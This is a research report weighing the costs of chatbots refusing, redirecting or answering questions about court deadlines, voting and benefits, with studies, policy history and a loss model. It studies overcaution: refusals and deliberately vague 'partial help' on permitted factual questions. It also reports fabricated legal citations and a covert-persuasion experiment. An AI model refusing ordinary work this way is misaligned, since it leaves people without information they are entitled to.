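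If the chance of winning each case has stayed the same, 80% more suits should eventually produce about 80% more wins and 80% more losses. Each loss means a $405 filing fee for the plaintiff, legal bills for the other side and work for the court. By mid-2025, the volume of docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) in the first 180 days of self-represented cases was 158% above its earlier average.

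These studies bear mainly on whether chatbots should draft complaints or encourage people to sue, and much less on whether a chatbot should tell a tenant her deadline. The people in the federal data were mostly plaintiffs who chose to sue, whereas the tenant is a defendant. She is also in a state court, where over 90% of American civil litigation takes place. Counts of new filings can't show whether more defendants are answering on time, which is where procedural help should have its clearest effect. In England and Wales, county court claims rose 30% between late 2022 and late 2025, but JUSTICE warns that recovery from the pandemic, among other things, could explain the rise.

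### How often chatbots refuse or hedge

The evidence on how often chatbots refuse court questions is mostly anecdotes and small studies. The voting audits graded thousands of answers, but there is no comparable count of how often current chatbots decline to explain a summons. In Do-Not-Answer, for instance, two older models refused a question about contesting a drunk-driving charge, but that was a single question, and it was not chosen to represent what people ask.

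Students at Stanford Law School (2024) watched people use chatbots for a legal problem in the autumn of 2023. They interviewed 43 adults, about half online and half at a family courthouse in Santa Clara County, California. Each person imagined coming home to an eviction notice, then chose ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing Chat and asked it for help. The students recorded how people reacted but didn't report a refusal rate.

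They did see behavior that affects how much harm errors and refusals do. People typed an average of only 1.6 prompts. Those new to AI asked very broad questions (one simply entered "renters rights"), so a chatbot that requires a precise question before answering may never get one. Average trust in the tool rose from 2.3 to 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 6 after people had used it. Some who said they didn't trust it still accepted specific facts, such as the number of days an ordinance allowed. In the loss model's terms, they were likely to act on a wrong deadline without checking it.

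When the students asked people what they would do next, the most common choice was to call or write to someone. A call to a legal aid office could correct a wrong deadline. But nobody in the study was actually facing eviction, and people who say they would call might not get through.

Legal experts have done more to describe good replies than to count bad ones. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But...*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) held workshops in which 20 legal experts considered realistic questions from the public. The experts tended to prefer replies that help people find relevant information and work out what to ask over definitive judgments about their cases. This rules out confidently predicting that a tenant will win her case, but it doesn't support refusing her question. A reply that gave her the deadline, the form and a legal aid number would fit the recommendation well.

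A useful audit would ask each question in a general and a personal form. The same fact answers "How long does a tenant have?" and "How long do I have?", so a chatbot that refuses only the second does so because it sounds like a request for advice. Graders would also need a checklist, like the one for Pennsylvania's registration deadline, to catch evasive replies.

### Invented cases and harm to other people

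The best-documented harm from legal answers occurs when a chatbot makes up a court decision and someone relies on it in a filing. By the end of May 2026, researcher Damien Charlotin had logged more than 400 American cases in which legal professionals submitted material that AI had made up (Brown, 2026, *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure*). A federal appeals court sanctioned one lawyer over a brief with 21 fictional citations and other errors.

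If trained lawyers miss these invented cases, a tenant is unlikely to catch them. But we can't tell from 400 examples how often chatbots invent cases, because we don't know the total they came from. Invented cases are also mainly a problem in legal argument. A tenant who wants to know when her answer to the lawsuit is due doesn't need a precedent, and she can check the date on the court's website. A chatbot could therefore be reliable enough to tell her a filing deadline even if it can't be trusted to write her brief.

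Answers can also harm people who never used the chatbot. Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in March 2026 over a woman who had settled a disability claim and then tried to reopen it. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to fire her lawyers and drafted arguments for her, and that this amounted to practicing law without a license. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI denies this, arguing that ChatGPT can't practice law because it is a tool and not a person.

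The loss model counts only effects on the user, so it would leave out Nippon's legal bills. Including them would raise the accuracy a chatbot needs before it drafts court papers. It would hardly change the accuracy needed to answer a question about a deadline, because an insurer has no legitimate interest in its opponent not knowing when to file.

### New York's bill on licensed advice

The Nippon case is an attempt to apply old licensing rules to a chatbot in court, whereas New York legislators tried to write a new rule. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced Senate Bill S7263 in April 2025. Its first version would have made the company or organization running a chatbot liable for any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill covered medicine and other licensed professions as well as law. Users could have sued for their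 losses, and a notice that the chatbot wasn't human would not have been a defense. A Senate committee approved the bill 6–0 in February 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots*.

In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) argued that a person who poses as a doctor and gives harmful advice commits a crime, and that chatbots should meet the same standard. Some chatbots had given users false medical license numbers. She said people could still ask questions and get general information and advice, as long as the chatbot didn't claim to be a licensed professional.

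The New York State Bar Association's AI committee also backed the bill, though it spoke only for itself and not for the whole association. In its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the committee agreed that chatbots giving professional-style advice could mislead the public, and that those who run them should pay for the damage when they break licensing laws. But it objected to applying one rule to fields as different as medicine and interior design. It warned that such a broad rule could discourage legitimate uses of AI, and suggested starting with the professions where the danger to health, safety or constitutional rights was most direct.

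Critics pointed out that the first version didn't match Gonzalez's description. In his Bloomberg Government article, Roberts observed that this version punished substantive information whether or not the chatbot claimed to be a lawyer. He predicted that companies would disable anything close to legal help and people without lawyers would lose the most. In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie likewise expected some companies to filter their legal chatbots heavily or abandon them.

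Their forecast is plausible because the bill would have made a company pay for harm from its wrong answers but not for harm from its refusals. If the company ignores the harm to refused users, it treats R as zero and its break-even accuracy is 100%, however useful the answers are to tenants. The risk of losing customers would give it a reason to answer, but legal questions are a small part of what a general chatbot does, and blocking them might lose it little business.

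Courts and legal aid groups would have faced the same pressure. The original definition in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) covered any "organization, institution or government entity" that deployed a chatbot. On a strict reading, a court's self-help chatbot could have created liability by explaining how to answer a summons. A judge might well have ruled that this was information rather than legal practice, but a cautious court administrator would have had to decide before any such ruling.

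In May 2026 the sponsors rewrote the bill. The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), forbids operators to knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would break the licensing laws. It no longer mentions substantive responses or allows private lawsuits. Instead the attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day, and an operator wouldn't be liable when a user deliberately got around its safeguards. This is much closer to what Gonzalez had described and to the narrow law against false claims of licensure that Roberts had asked for. It would also give companies far less reason to refuse the tenant's question, since a chatbot can state a deadline without calling itself a lawyer.

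The rewritten bill didn't pass. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, the day the legislature adjourned, and lists no vote by the full Senate. The New York State Academy of Family Physicians' *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026) notes that bills that failed to pass both houses this year die and need new numbers in the next session. As of December 2026, S7263 isn't law, so nobody has been able to observe how companies would have responded to either version.

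### OpenAI's clause on licensed advice

A change in OpenAI's rules caused a similar argument in 2025. The usage policies that took effect on October 29 barred people from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Posts on LinkedIn claimed that ChatGPT could no longer give legal advice, and some lawyers celebrated.

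OpenAI said that the model's behavior hadn't changed. Karan Singhal, who led its health AI team, wrote that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand legal and health information. OpenAI said it made the update to have one set of policies for all its products. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* noted that earlier versions of the policies already contained a similar warning. ChatGPT was still drafting contracts on request when Bloomberg Government reported on the change in November.

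The episode is a reason not to infer refusals from policy documents. The clause governed what users could do with the product, and OpenAI could enforce it against them without training the model to decline anything. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, read it as an attempt to shift responsibility to the user. If so, the tenant would have received her answer and borne the risk that it was wrong, which is a different problem from overcaution.

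OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, now bar people from making or supplying an AI tool that gives other people tailored advice in a licensed field, unless a professional is involved. They also forbid implying that the AI holds professional credentials. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own eviction isn't building a tool for others, so the clause on tailored advice no longer seems to cover her. A tenants' association that used OpenAI's models to run an advice chatbot would need to involve a lawyer before it told members whether to fight or move out, but it could still tell them that they have ten court days.

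## What people do after a refusal

If a chatbot won't tell a tenant when to answer an eviction summons, she can reword the question, look elsewhere or give up. The harm from the refusal depends mostly on which she does.

Some people ask again. The New York Times interviewed voters who used chatbots to choose candidates in the 2026 primaries (The Philadelphia Inquirer republished the article). When Claude declined to tell Mia Taylor how to vote, she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, and got an answer. Chris Johnson overcame ChatGPT's reluctance by asking it to go by the candidates' voting history. However, both wanted recommendations rather than factual information such as deadlines, and the article may underrepresent people who gave up at the first refusal, because they would have had less to report.

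Chat logs can't show how many people give up after a refusal. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 conversations in which people asked what to buy. Only 18 contained a relevant follow-up message, and none revealed whether the person bought anything. Likewise, a user who sends no further messages after an assistant refuses a question about a court date may have found the date on the court's website or stopped looking.

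### How people rate refusals

Most research on reactions to refusals measures how much people like them. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort the replies in 49,938 comparisons. The categories included ethical refusals, which cite law, morality or safety; technical refusals, which cite a limitation, such as having no access to current data; and disclaimers, which mention a concern or a limitation but still attempt an answer.

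| Type of reply | Share of all replies | How often users preferred it | How often users preferred it to an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

Ordinary answers won 36% of the time because many comparisons ended in ties. Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers a reply's chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after adjusting for the models involved and the length and relevance of the replies.

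About 70% of the ethical refusals followed prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as harmful. Users disliked these refusals more than refusals of flagged prompts. Users were more forgiving of longer ethical refusals, perhaps because they gave reasons or alternatives, but Pasch measured only their length.

A refusal to answer a civic question could sound either ethical or technical. "I can't give legal advice" sounds ethical, while Gemini's "I'm still learning how to answer this question" sounds technical, even though the refusal was due to company policy. Pasch's results suggest that the second wording would annoy people less, but it might do more harm if it led someone to try again later instead of looking up a deadline now.

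*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection, partial help and full help. The study recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight replies. Participants read a question and a motive for asking it, either harmless or malicious, and then saw a reply written in advance. They rated it on seven-point scales that included helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again.

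Participants rated full help highest, whatever the motive. Partial help came second, lowering positive ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explained refusals and redirections ranked between partial help and flat refusals, with explained refusals rated slightly higher than redirections. Participants noticed the differences, as the kind of reply accounted for about 52% of the variation in how far they thought the chatbot had complied.

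This ranking is a poor guide to harm for civic questions. Zheng, Hu and colleagues define partial help as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no indication that anything has been withheld. "Deadlines vary by state, so it is wise to register early" fits that definition. A voter who gets this reply may not realize that she still needs to look up the date, whereas a flat refusal would make that obvious.

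The experiment probably also understates the value of a good redirect. Its redirects suggested a related topic, such as comedy films for someone who had asked for classic jokes. A link to the official page with the registration deadline is much more useful than that. None of the experiment's questions concerned voting, benefits or court procedure.

Preference ratings measure annoyance, which can be a poor sign of whether someone will miss a deadline. Suppose one voter gets a curt refusal, searches for the date in irritation and registers on time. Another gets a friendly but vague reply and registers too late. The second reply would get the higher rating, so a developer who relied on such ratings could end up replacing refusals with friendly replies that still don't answer the question.

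### People who search instead

A refusal does little harm if people can learn as much from a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, compared learning from search engines and chatbots on political issues in the UK. In their main trial, 1,147 people rated true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the claims again.

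Research strengthened people's belief in true claims relative to false ones by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The effect was 0.26 on the study's scale, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed it by 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.09 to 0.13. In a further trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or to agree with the user also made no difference.

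People spent an average of 19.8 minutes on their two topics with a search engine and 17.9 minutes with a chatbot, a difference of about one minute per topic. Someone who searches after a refusal therefore loses about that minute plus the time she spent asking the chatbot, and ends up about as well informed as if the chatbot had answered.

The same result weakens the case for refusing, because the people who searched didn't end up better informed than those who used a chatbot. If search and chatbots are equally reliable, a refusal wastes a minute and prevents no errors. Refusing can help people who then search only if search is more accurate. That is more likely for a registration deadline, which an official page gives, than for a disputed political issue. However, Luettgau and colleagues did not test the newer chatbots that can search the web.

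The trial can't show how many people would search after a refusal and how many would give up, because the researchers told everyone in the search group to search. This split matters because, in the decision model, if nobody checks the chatbot's answers, the accuracy it needs is roughly the share of users who would find the right answer on their own.

Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two nationally representative US experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, that randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but about as much as Google users. The group with no help resembles people who give up after a refusal, so these results suggest that most of the harm from refusals falls on people who don't look elsewhere.

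### Links, official websites and phone lines

A redirect helps only if the user follows it and finds the answer. Chapekis and Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analyzed a month of browsing by 900 US adults who had agreed to be tracked. According to The Decoder, the data covered nearly 69,000 Google searches. People clicked an ordinary result in 15% of searches without an AI summary and in 8% of those with one. They clicked a source inside the summary only 1% of the time.

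People can read the answer on the results page or reword the search, so these figures don't mean that 85% of ordinary searches failed. In the study, which Pew Research Center ran, people ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with a summary and 16% of those without. Ending a session is a poor measure of giving up, because many of those who stopped at a summary had probably found what they wanted, and Pew also counted a session as over once someone left the browser for five seconds.

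The 1% figure is more troubling for answers that come with a link. In the decision model's example, half of users open the link to check, which cuts the expected loss from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time from 10 to 5.5. If only 1% open it, the loss is 9.9, so the link offers almost no protection. People facing eviction would presumably check more often than people making everyday searches, but they would have to check far more often for the share to reach half.

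After a redirect that contains no answer, people have a stronger reason to click, so the 1% figure is probably far too low for them. Some still won't make the effort. *In pursuit of informed voters* studied voting advice applications, which compare a person's views with those of political parties. It notes that voters frequently struggle to understand the statements in these tools and often make little effort to work them out. But misunderstanding one statement matters little, and people may try harder when they could lose a benefit or a home.

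Official websites are usually the best source for a rule or a date, but States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that the AI products it tested directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time. A correct page can also be hard to find or understand. People who phone state benefits offices instead often wait more than an hour.

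Distrust may stop some people from using official sources. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of US adults trust information from government agencies. But people can distrust the government's claims about the economy and still believe the date on a court summons.

In JUSTICE's UK survey, only 6% of people who used a chatbot for a legal dispute relied on it alone. This is the best sign that most people have somewhere else to turn, though the respondents' other sources may not have answered their question.

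### Who asks, and who has the weakest fallback

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of those, 40% sought information about registration, polling places or voting by mail (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). That is about 3% of all adults, or several million people. The 40% figure is based on only 427 respondents and has a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points.

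Other surveys give much higher figures, probably because their questions were broader. Schaul and Duncan cited one in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never use chatbots for information about politics, so up to 44% sometimes do. A Change Research poll of 1,892 registered voters in May 2026 found that 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* Many more people will see AI answers in Google's search results without choosing to use a chatbot.

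Young people are more likely to ask chatbots about elections. In Pew's survey, 11% of adults under 50 were using them for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. The Change Research poll found that voters of color were also among the most likely to plan on asking. In the study of states that mail out sample ballots and polling-place locations, young people and those with less education seemed to benefit most. Refusals may therefore disproportionately affect people who benefit a lot from being told the facts.

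Polls of the general public are a poor guide to how much these users trust chatbots. In a poll reported by Fortune (2024), about two-thirds of US adults had little or no confidence that chatbots and AI search results were reliable. Yet when Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people after the UK's 2024 election, 87% of those who had used chatbots for political information considered them accurate. People who distrust chatbots are less likely to use them. Those who do use them may therefore be less likely to check an answer, which would increase both the harm from errors and the benefit of correct answers.

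Some users would not have looked anywhere else for an answer, and they may not start calling an agency after a refusal. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analyzed large collections of conversations in many languages, argues that chatbots handle some questions people would once have taken to a search engine, a government website or another person, and others they would have taken "nowhere at all". It also found that much political use of AI is practical work involving documents and institutions.

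After a refusal, people with limited English are likely to have fewer good alternatives than others. The audits found that chatbots answered less often in Spanish and seldom cited official pages in that language. A phone line may not help someone who can't find an interpreter.

Lack of time is another obstacle. Jeremiah Hain, a psychotherapist in Los Angeles, told The New York Times that he used ChatGPT to choose candidates because he didn't have time for the research he had done before past elections. Someone who works during office hours has a similar problem when a chatbot tells her to phone the court.

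An official page may not replace an explanation for people who read poorly. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a chatbot version of a voting advice application said it made complex terminology less of an obstacle. The researchers did not recruit people for low literacy, so this is only weak evidence that people who read poorly would benefit.

A disability can make some sources of help unusable. A blind person can't use a form that doesn't work with her screen reader, and a deaf person may be unable to use a redirect that offers only a phone number. A chatbot that gives a deadline in text might help both, if its app is accessible.

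### The missing trial

None of these studies randomly assigns people to receive a refusal, a redirect or an answer and then checks whether they registered to vote, claimed a benefit or appeared in court. A trial that did so could measure the harm from refusals directly.

Earlier studies have used parts of this design. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) studied fact-checking in three countries, comparing a control group with groups that received links, fixed information or a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) shows that researchers can also alter a chatbot's behavior for weeks at a time. In that experiment, which had 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views.

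The trial could recruit people who are eligible to vote but not registered, people who probably qualify for SNAP but don't receive it, and people with a new court summons. Each would get free access to a chatbot. When someone asked a procedural question, the chatbot would randomly give a refusal, a redirect to the exact official page, or an answer with a link to that page. Randomizing people at enrollment instead would dilute the effect, because many would never ask such a question.

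The next day, researchers would ask participants what their deadline was and where they had found it. This would show how many of the refused users had found the right answer, a wrong one or nothing. If about 15% found nothing, roughly 550 refused users would be enough to estimate that share to within three percentage points. This first stage would be fairly cheap and would replace the invented figures in the decision model with measured ones.

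Later, with participants' consent, the researchers would check voter files, benefit records and court dockets. They should compare participants by the reply the software assigned them, including those who reworded the question and got an answer. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment identifies the effect of the assignment, but not automatically the effect of what happens in the conversation. People who persist after a refusal may differ from those who don't, so excluding them would bias the result.

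The table shows estimates of how many people the trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a refusal and an answer. The SNAP row uses the enrollment rate among callers in the Pennsylvania trial and assumes that 15% of refused users find no substitute. The differences in the other rows are assumptions, and the one for turnout is close to the effect of moving a polling place.

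| Outcome | After an answer | After a refusal | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolling in SNAP | 22.6% | 20.2% | 4,600 | 14,000 |
| Registering to vote | 33% | 30% | 3,800 | 11,000 |
| Filing an answer to a lawsuit | 30% | 27% | 3,600 | 11,000 |
| Voting, among registered people | 60% | 59% | 37,800 | 113,000 |

The effect of a redirect would be harder to distinguish from that of an answer. If a redirect prevented half the harm of a refusal, the SNAP trial would need about four times as many people to detect the remaining difference. It would also need extra participants from the groups with the worst alternatives when an assistant refuses. If one in ten participants read little English, a trial of 14,000 would include about 470 of them in each group, which is only enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points or more.

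The hardest problem is ethical, because researchers shouldn't withhold a deadline from a tenant who has ten days to save her home. The court version of the trial should therefore compare only a good redirect with an answer. For voter registration, researchers could run the trial months before the deadline and send everyone the correct date a few weeks before it arrives. This would protect participants but prevent some of the harm the trial is meant to measure, so the trial would underestimate it.

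A company already planning to change its policy could avoid part of this problem. When Google replaced its election summaries with links in February 2026, it could have made the change for a randomly chosen half of its users first. If enough users in both groups had agreed to let researchers check their voting records, the researchers could have compared the groups without withholding summaries from anyone who would otherwise have kept them.

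## Refusing, redirecting or answering: a worked comparison

Nobody has run that trial, but companies still have to decide what their assistants do with questions such as "How do I register to vote in Ohio?" or "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?" They have five main options:

- A flat refusal gives no information about voting.
- A refusal with a link sends the voter to the page of the state election site that answers the question.
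- A links-only reply lists web pages and leaves the voter to choose among them, as Google's did in February 2026.
- An ordinary answer is one the model writes from its training data and, usually, a web search.
- A checked-data answer takes its dates and rules from a database that researchers keep current, and links to the state election site.

### How checked data gets into an answer

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use election information from Democracy Works, the US nonprofit that runs TurboVote. Its researchers collect rules and dates from state and local election offices, watch for changes, and supply the data through an API that a company's software can query automatically.

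Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* explains how developers should use the data. When a voter asks "When do I have to register?", the assistant first asks which state she lives in. It then looks up the deadline in the database at that moment, because a copy saved weeks ago may be out of date. The reply gives the date and links to the state's election site. It should also mention exceptions. For example, telling everyone that the voting age is 18 would mislead 17-year-olds in states that let them vote in some elections. If no authoritative data exist, the assistant should decline to answer.

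Democracy Works tells developers not to let a model paraphrase the data, because a paraphrase could change the meaning, but it also discourages showing raw data without an explanation. A developer could do both by inserting the date exactly as the database returns it and letting the model write only the text around it.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on October 20 that the data were live in ChatGPT for US users in all languages, with links to official sources. Pennsylvania's registration deadline had passed the day before. If the data went live on the day of the announcement, they came too late for Pennsylvanians who still had to register.

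As Richardson described, Google had announced in September that it was adding data from Democracy Works and from state and local governments to its AI products. Google's *What is the Civic Information API?* describes another service, which looks up polling places by home address during certain elections. An assistant connected to that service could itself ask for the voter's address and name the polling place.

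Anthropic keeps the checked data outside the answer. Claude answers as usual, and the app adds a banner that links to TurboVote. States United recommends banners partly because they keep working when a company changes the format of its answers. But if Claude gives the wrong deadline, the error stays on the screen, and the banner helps only the voters who click it. Bernard notes that the sample banner warns that Claude's information may be out of date, which gives voters a reason to click.

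Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) argues for answering inside the chatbot because some voters drop out at every extra click. Pew's browsing data support this, since people clicked a source inside Google's AI summaries only 1% of the time. But Democracy Works has a stake in the argument because it sells the election data chatbots would use.

ChatGPT, Google's products and TurboVote all use the same supplier's database, so a wrong date in it could reach all three at once. The state's own site is therefore a better check on ChatGPT than TurboVote is.

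### Votes lost per million people who ask

In this example, a million eligible voters each ask an assistant how to register or vote by mail. A vote is lost if the voter would have cast a valid ballot after a correct and complete answer but doesn't after the reply she gets. The table lists the inputs for estimating how many votes are lost when the assistant refuses, redirects or answers.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
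|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused users who find no answer elsewhere | 3% | 15% | 30% | Assumed |
| Refused users who act on a wrong answer from elsewhere | 1% | 4% | 9% | Assumed |
| Share of these failures that an exact link prevents | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Assumed |
| Share that a list of links prevents | One-third | One-third | One-third | Assumed |
| Ordinary answers that could mislead a voter | 1% | 5.9% | 12% | Measured by States United, IFPG and de la Fuente and colleagues |
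| Share of misleading answers that checked data prevents | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Assumed |
| Users who act on an answer without checking it | 100% | 100% | 100% | Assumed |
| Chance that having no answer, or a misleading one, costs a vote | 10% | 10% | 10% | Assumed |

Only the error rates come from measurements. States United found no errors in its second round, but that round included at most 323 written answers, and a true error rate of about 1% could still produce that result. The two-thirds figure for an exact link is close to the one in the decision model's redirect example. A list of links should help less, because on average only 1.6 of the 9.6 links in Google's lists led to state government pages. The two-thirds figure for checked data is a guess based on ISD's audit, where about half the errors were outdated facts that a current database should correct.

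The 10% is also a guess. It means nine out of ten people who lack the right answer either vote anyway or wouldn't have voted even with it. In the central case, a flat refusal lowers turnout among people who ask by 1.9 percentage points. That is plausible, since it falls between the Los Angeles estimate of about 1.2 points for the average voter and the possible four points for those who had trouble finding their new polling place.

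The true figure is probably higher for registration, because people who miss the deadline usually can't vote, and lower for mail voting, because most people can go to the polls instead. Changing the figure for every option changes the totals but not the ranking.

| Reply | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 4,000 | 19,000 | 39,000 |
| Links only | 2,700 | 12,700 | 26,000 |
| Refusal with an exact link | 1,300 | 6,300 | 13,000 |
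| Ordinary answer | 1,000 | 5,900 | 12,000 |
| Checked-data answer with an official link | 300 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

An ordinary answer and a refusal with an exact link are practically tied, since the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either. The gap between a checked-data answer and a flat refusal is much larger: in the central case, the checked-data answer saves 17,000 more votes per million people. Pew's October survey implies that several million adults asked chatbots about voting procedure. If 5 million eligible voters did, replacing flat refusals with checked-data answers would save about 85,000 votes nationwide.

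### What changes the ranking

The options rank in the same order in all three cases partly because the low case combines easy searching with accurate answers, and the high case combines hard searching with inaccurate ones. In practice, a chatbot can get a question wrong even when the answer is easy to look up. The next table starts from the central case and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Flat refusal | Links only | Refusal with exact link | Ordinary answer | Checked-data answer |
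|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,000 | 12,700 | 6,300 | 5,900 | 2,000 |
| Only 4% of refused users fail to find the right answer | 4,000 | 2,700 | 1,300 | 5,900 | 2,000 |
| 39% of refused users fail | 39,000 | 26,000 | 13,000 | 5,900 | 2,000 |
| 12% of ordinary answers mislead | 19,000 | 12,700 | 6,300 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| 29% mislead, counting incomplete answers | 19,000 | 12,700 | 6,300 | 29,000 | 9,700 |
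| Half of users check the answer and correct any error | 19,000 | 12,700 | 6,300 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| An exact link prevents only a third of failures | 19,000 | 12,700 | 12,700 | 5,900 | 2,000 |
| A misleading answer costs a vote twice as often as no answer | 23,000 | 15,300 | 7,700 | 11,800 | 3,900 |

The case for or against refusing depends most on the share of refused users who fail to find the right answer, which no study has measured for voting questions. If that share is only 4%, the ordinary answer becomes the worst option and a refusal with an exact link becomes the best, ahead even of using checked data.

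In the central case, ordinary answers do less harm than a flat refusal when at least 81% of them are free of misleading errors. The threshold is about 87% when the alternative is a list of links and 94% when it is an exact link. If only 4% of refused users fail, the three thresholds rise to 96%, 97% and 99%. If 39% fail, the thresholds drop to 61%, 74% and 87%.

Some chatbots meet these thresholds and others don't. In IFPG's October sample, about 42% of the faulty answers about voting could mislead a voter. Applying that share to Bot Mutiny's figures for each product implies that about 4% of ChatGPT's answers, 11% of Copilot's and 14% of Claude's could mislead a voter. At those rates, ChatGPT's ordinary answers do less harm than a refusal with an exact link. Copilot's do more harm than a refusal with an exact link but slightly less than one with a list of links. Claude's do more harm than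 a refusal with a list of links but less than a flat refusal.

The figure for Claude doesn't include the effect of its banner. The banner would have to correct the mistake for about 55% of the voters Claude misleads to bring Claude's loss down to that of an exact link. If people click it as rarely as they click the sources in Google's summaries, it will make almost no difference. They may click it more often, since a banner is easier to see than a citation. Anthropic could publish the click rate.

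Companies can also improve accuracy by paying for a better model. De la Fuente and colleagues collected answers at an average cost of 17.5 cents each from GPT-5.5 and 1.7 cents each from DeepSeek V4 Pro. A fifth of DeepSeek's English answers were outdated, while no more than 11% of GPT-5.5's had a fault of any kind. Moving a million questions from DeepSeek to GPT-5.5 would cost about $158,000 more and prevent at least 90,000 misleading answers. If a tenth of those answers would have led someone to lose their vote, the switch would cost about $18 per vote saved.

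### The case for strict blocking

Stanusch and colleagues, writing for AI Forensics, argue that companies should block critical topics such as elections "unless other effective safeguards are proposed", and should do so equally in every language.

Error rates in early 2024 support the case for refusing. Experts who tested five models that January rated 40% of the answers harmful, according to PBS. When they asked where to vote in the ZIP code 19121, a mostly Black neighborhood of Philadelphia, Gemini replied that no voting precinct with that code existed. If all the harmful answers were as likely to lose a vote as the misleading ones in the estimate, ordinary answers would have lost 40,000 votes per million people, slightly more than a flat refusal loses even in the high case. Some of the harmful answers probably did other kinds of damage, so the true loss may have been lower. Google's decision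 to block was still defensible at the time, although a link to the state's election page would have served voters better than a suggestion to try Google Search.

At late-2026 error rates, the argument for flat refusals holds only if nearly everyone can find the answer elsewhere. Stanusch and colleagues worry about propaganda as well as errors, but a company can block requests for propaganda and still answer questions about voter registration. The researchers recognize that moderation can withhold harmless information, but they didn't estimate how often it did or how much this harmed voters.

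They are right that safeguards shouldn't depend on the voter's language. But blocking every language equally would still harm some voters more, because they have fewer other sources of help. In ISD's audit, outdated or inaccurate answers were one and a half times as common in Spanish as in English. If IFPG's 5.9% is raised by the same proportion, answering would lose about 8,900 votes per million Spanish speakers who ask. If Spanish speakers have as much trouble searching as people in the high case, a flat refusal would lose 39,000 votes per million and an exact link would lose 13,000, probably more when the official page is only in English.

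Some auditors count better blocking as progress. AlgorithmWatch says in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* that its research made Copilot's German safeguards against election misinformation substantially more reliable. These safeguards help voters only if they stop more false answers than useful ones. Under the European Commission's election guidelines, as summarized in Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, chatbot answers should rest on reliable sources such as official sites. That approach is closer to answering from checked data than to blocking.

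### The case for answering

Anthropic argues that models can help the democratic process if they answer questions about voting accurately and impartially. OpenAI points out that people already ask ChatGPT how to register and where to vote. Google now shows the kinds of facts it once blocked.

The estimate supports answering over flat refusal for all three chatbots with separate IFPG figures. But it doesn't show that ordinary answers are better than a good link, and for Copilot and Claude they seem to be worse. The companies' best argument for answering is therefore checked data, but the advantage of checked data in the estimate comes from an assumed error rate. OpenAI and Google could settle this by publishing how often ChatGPT and Gemini give a wrong date when they have the checked data.

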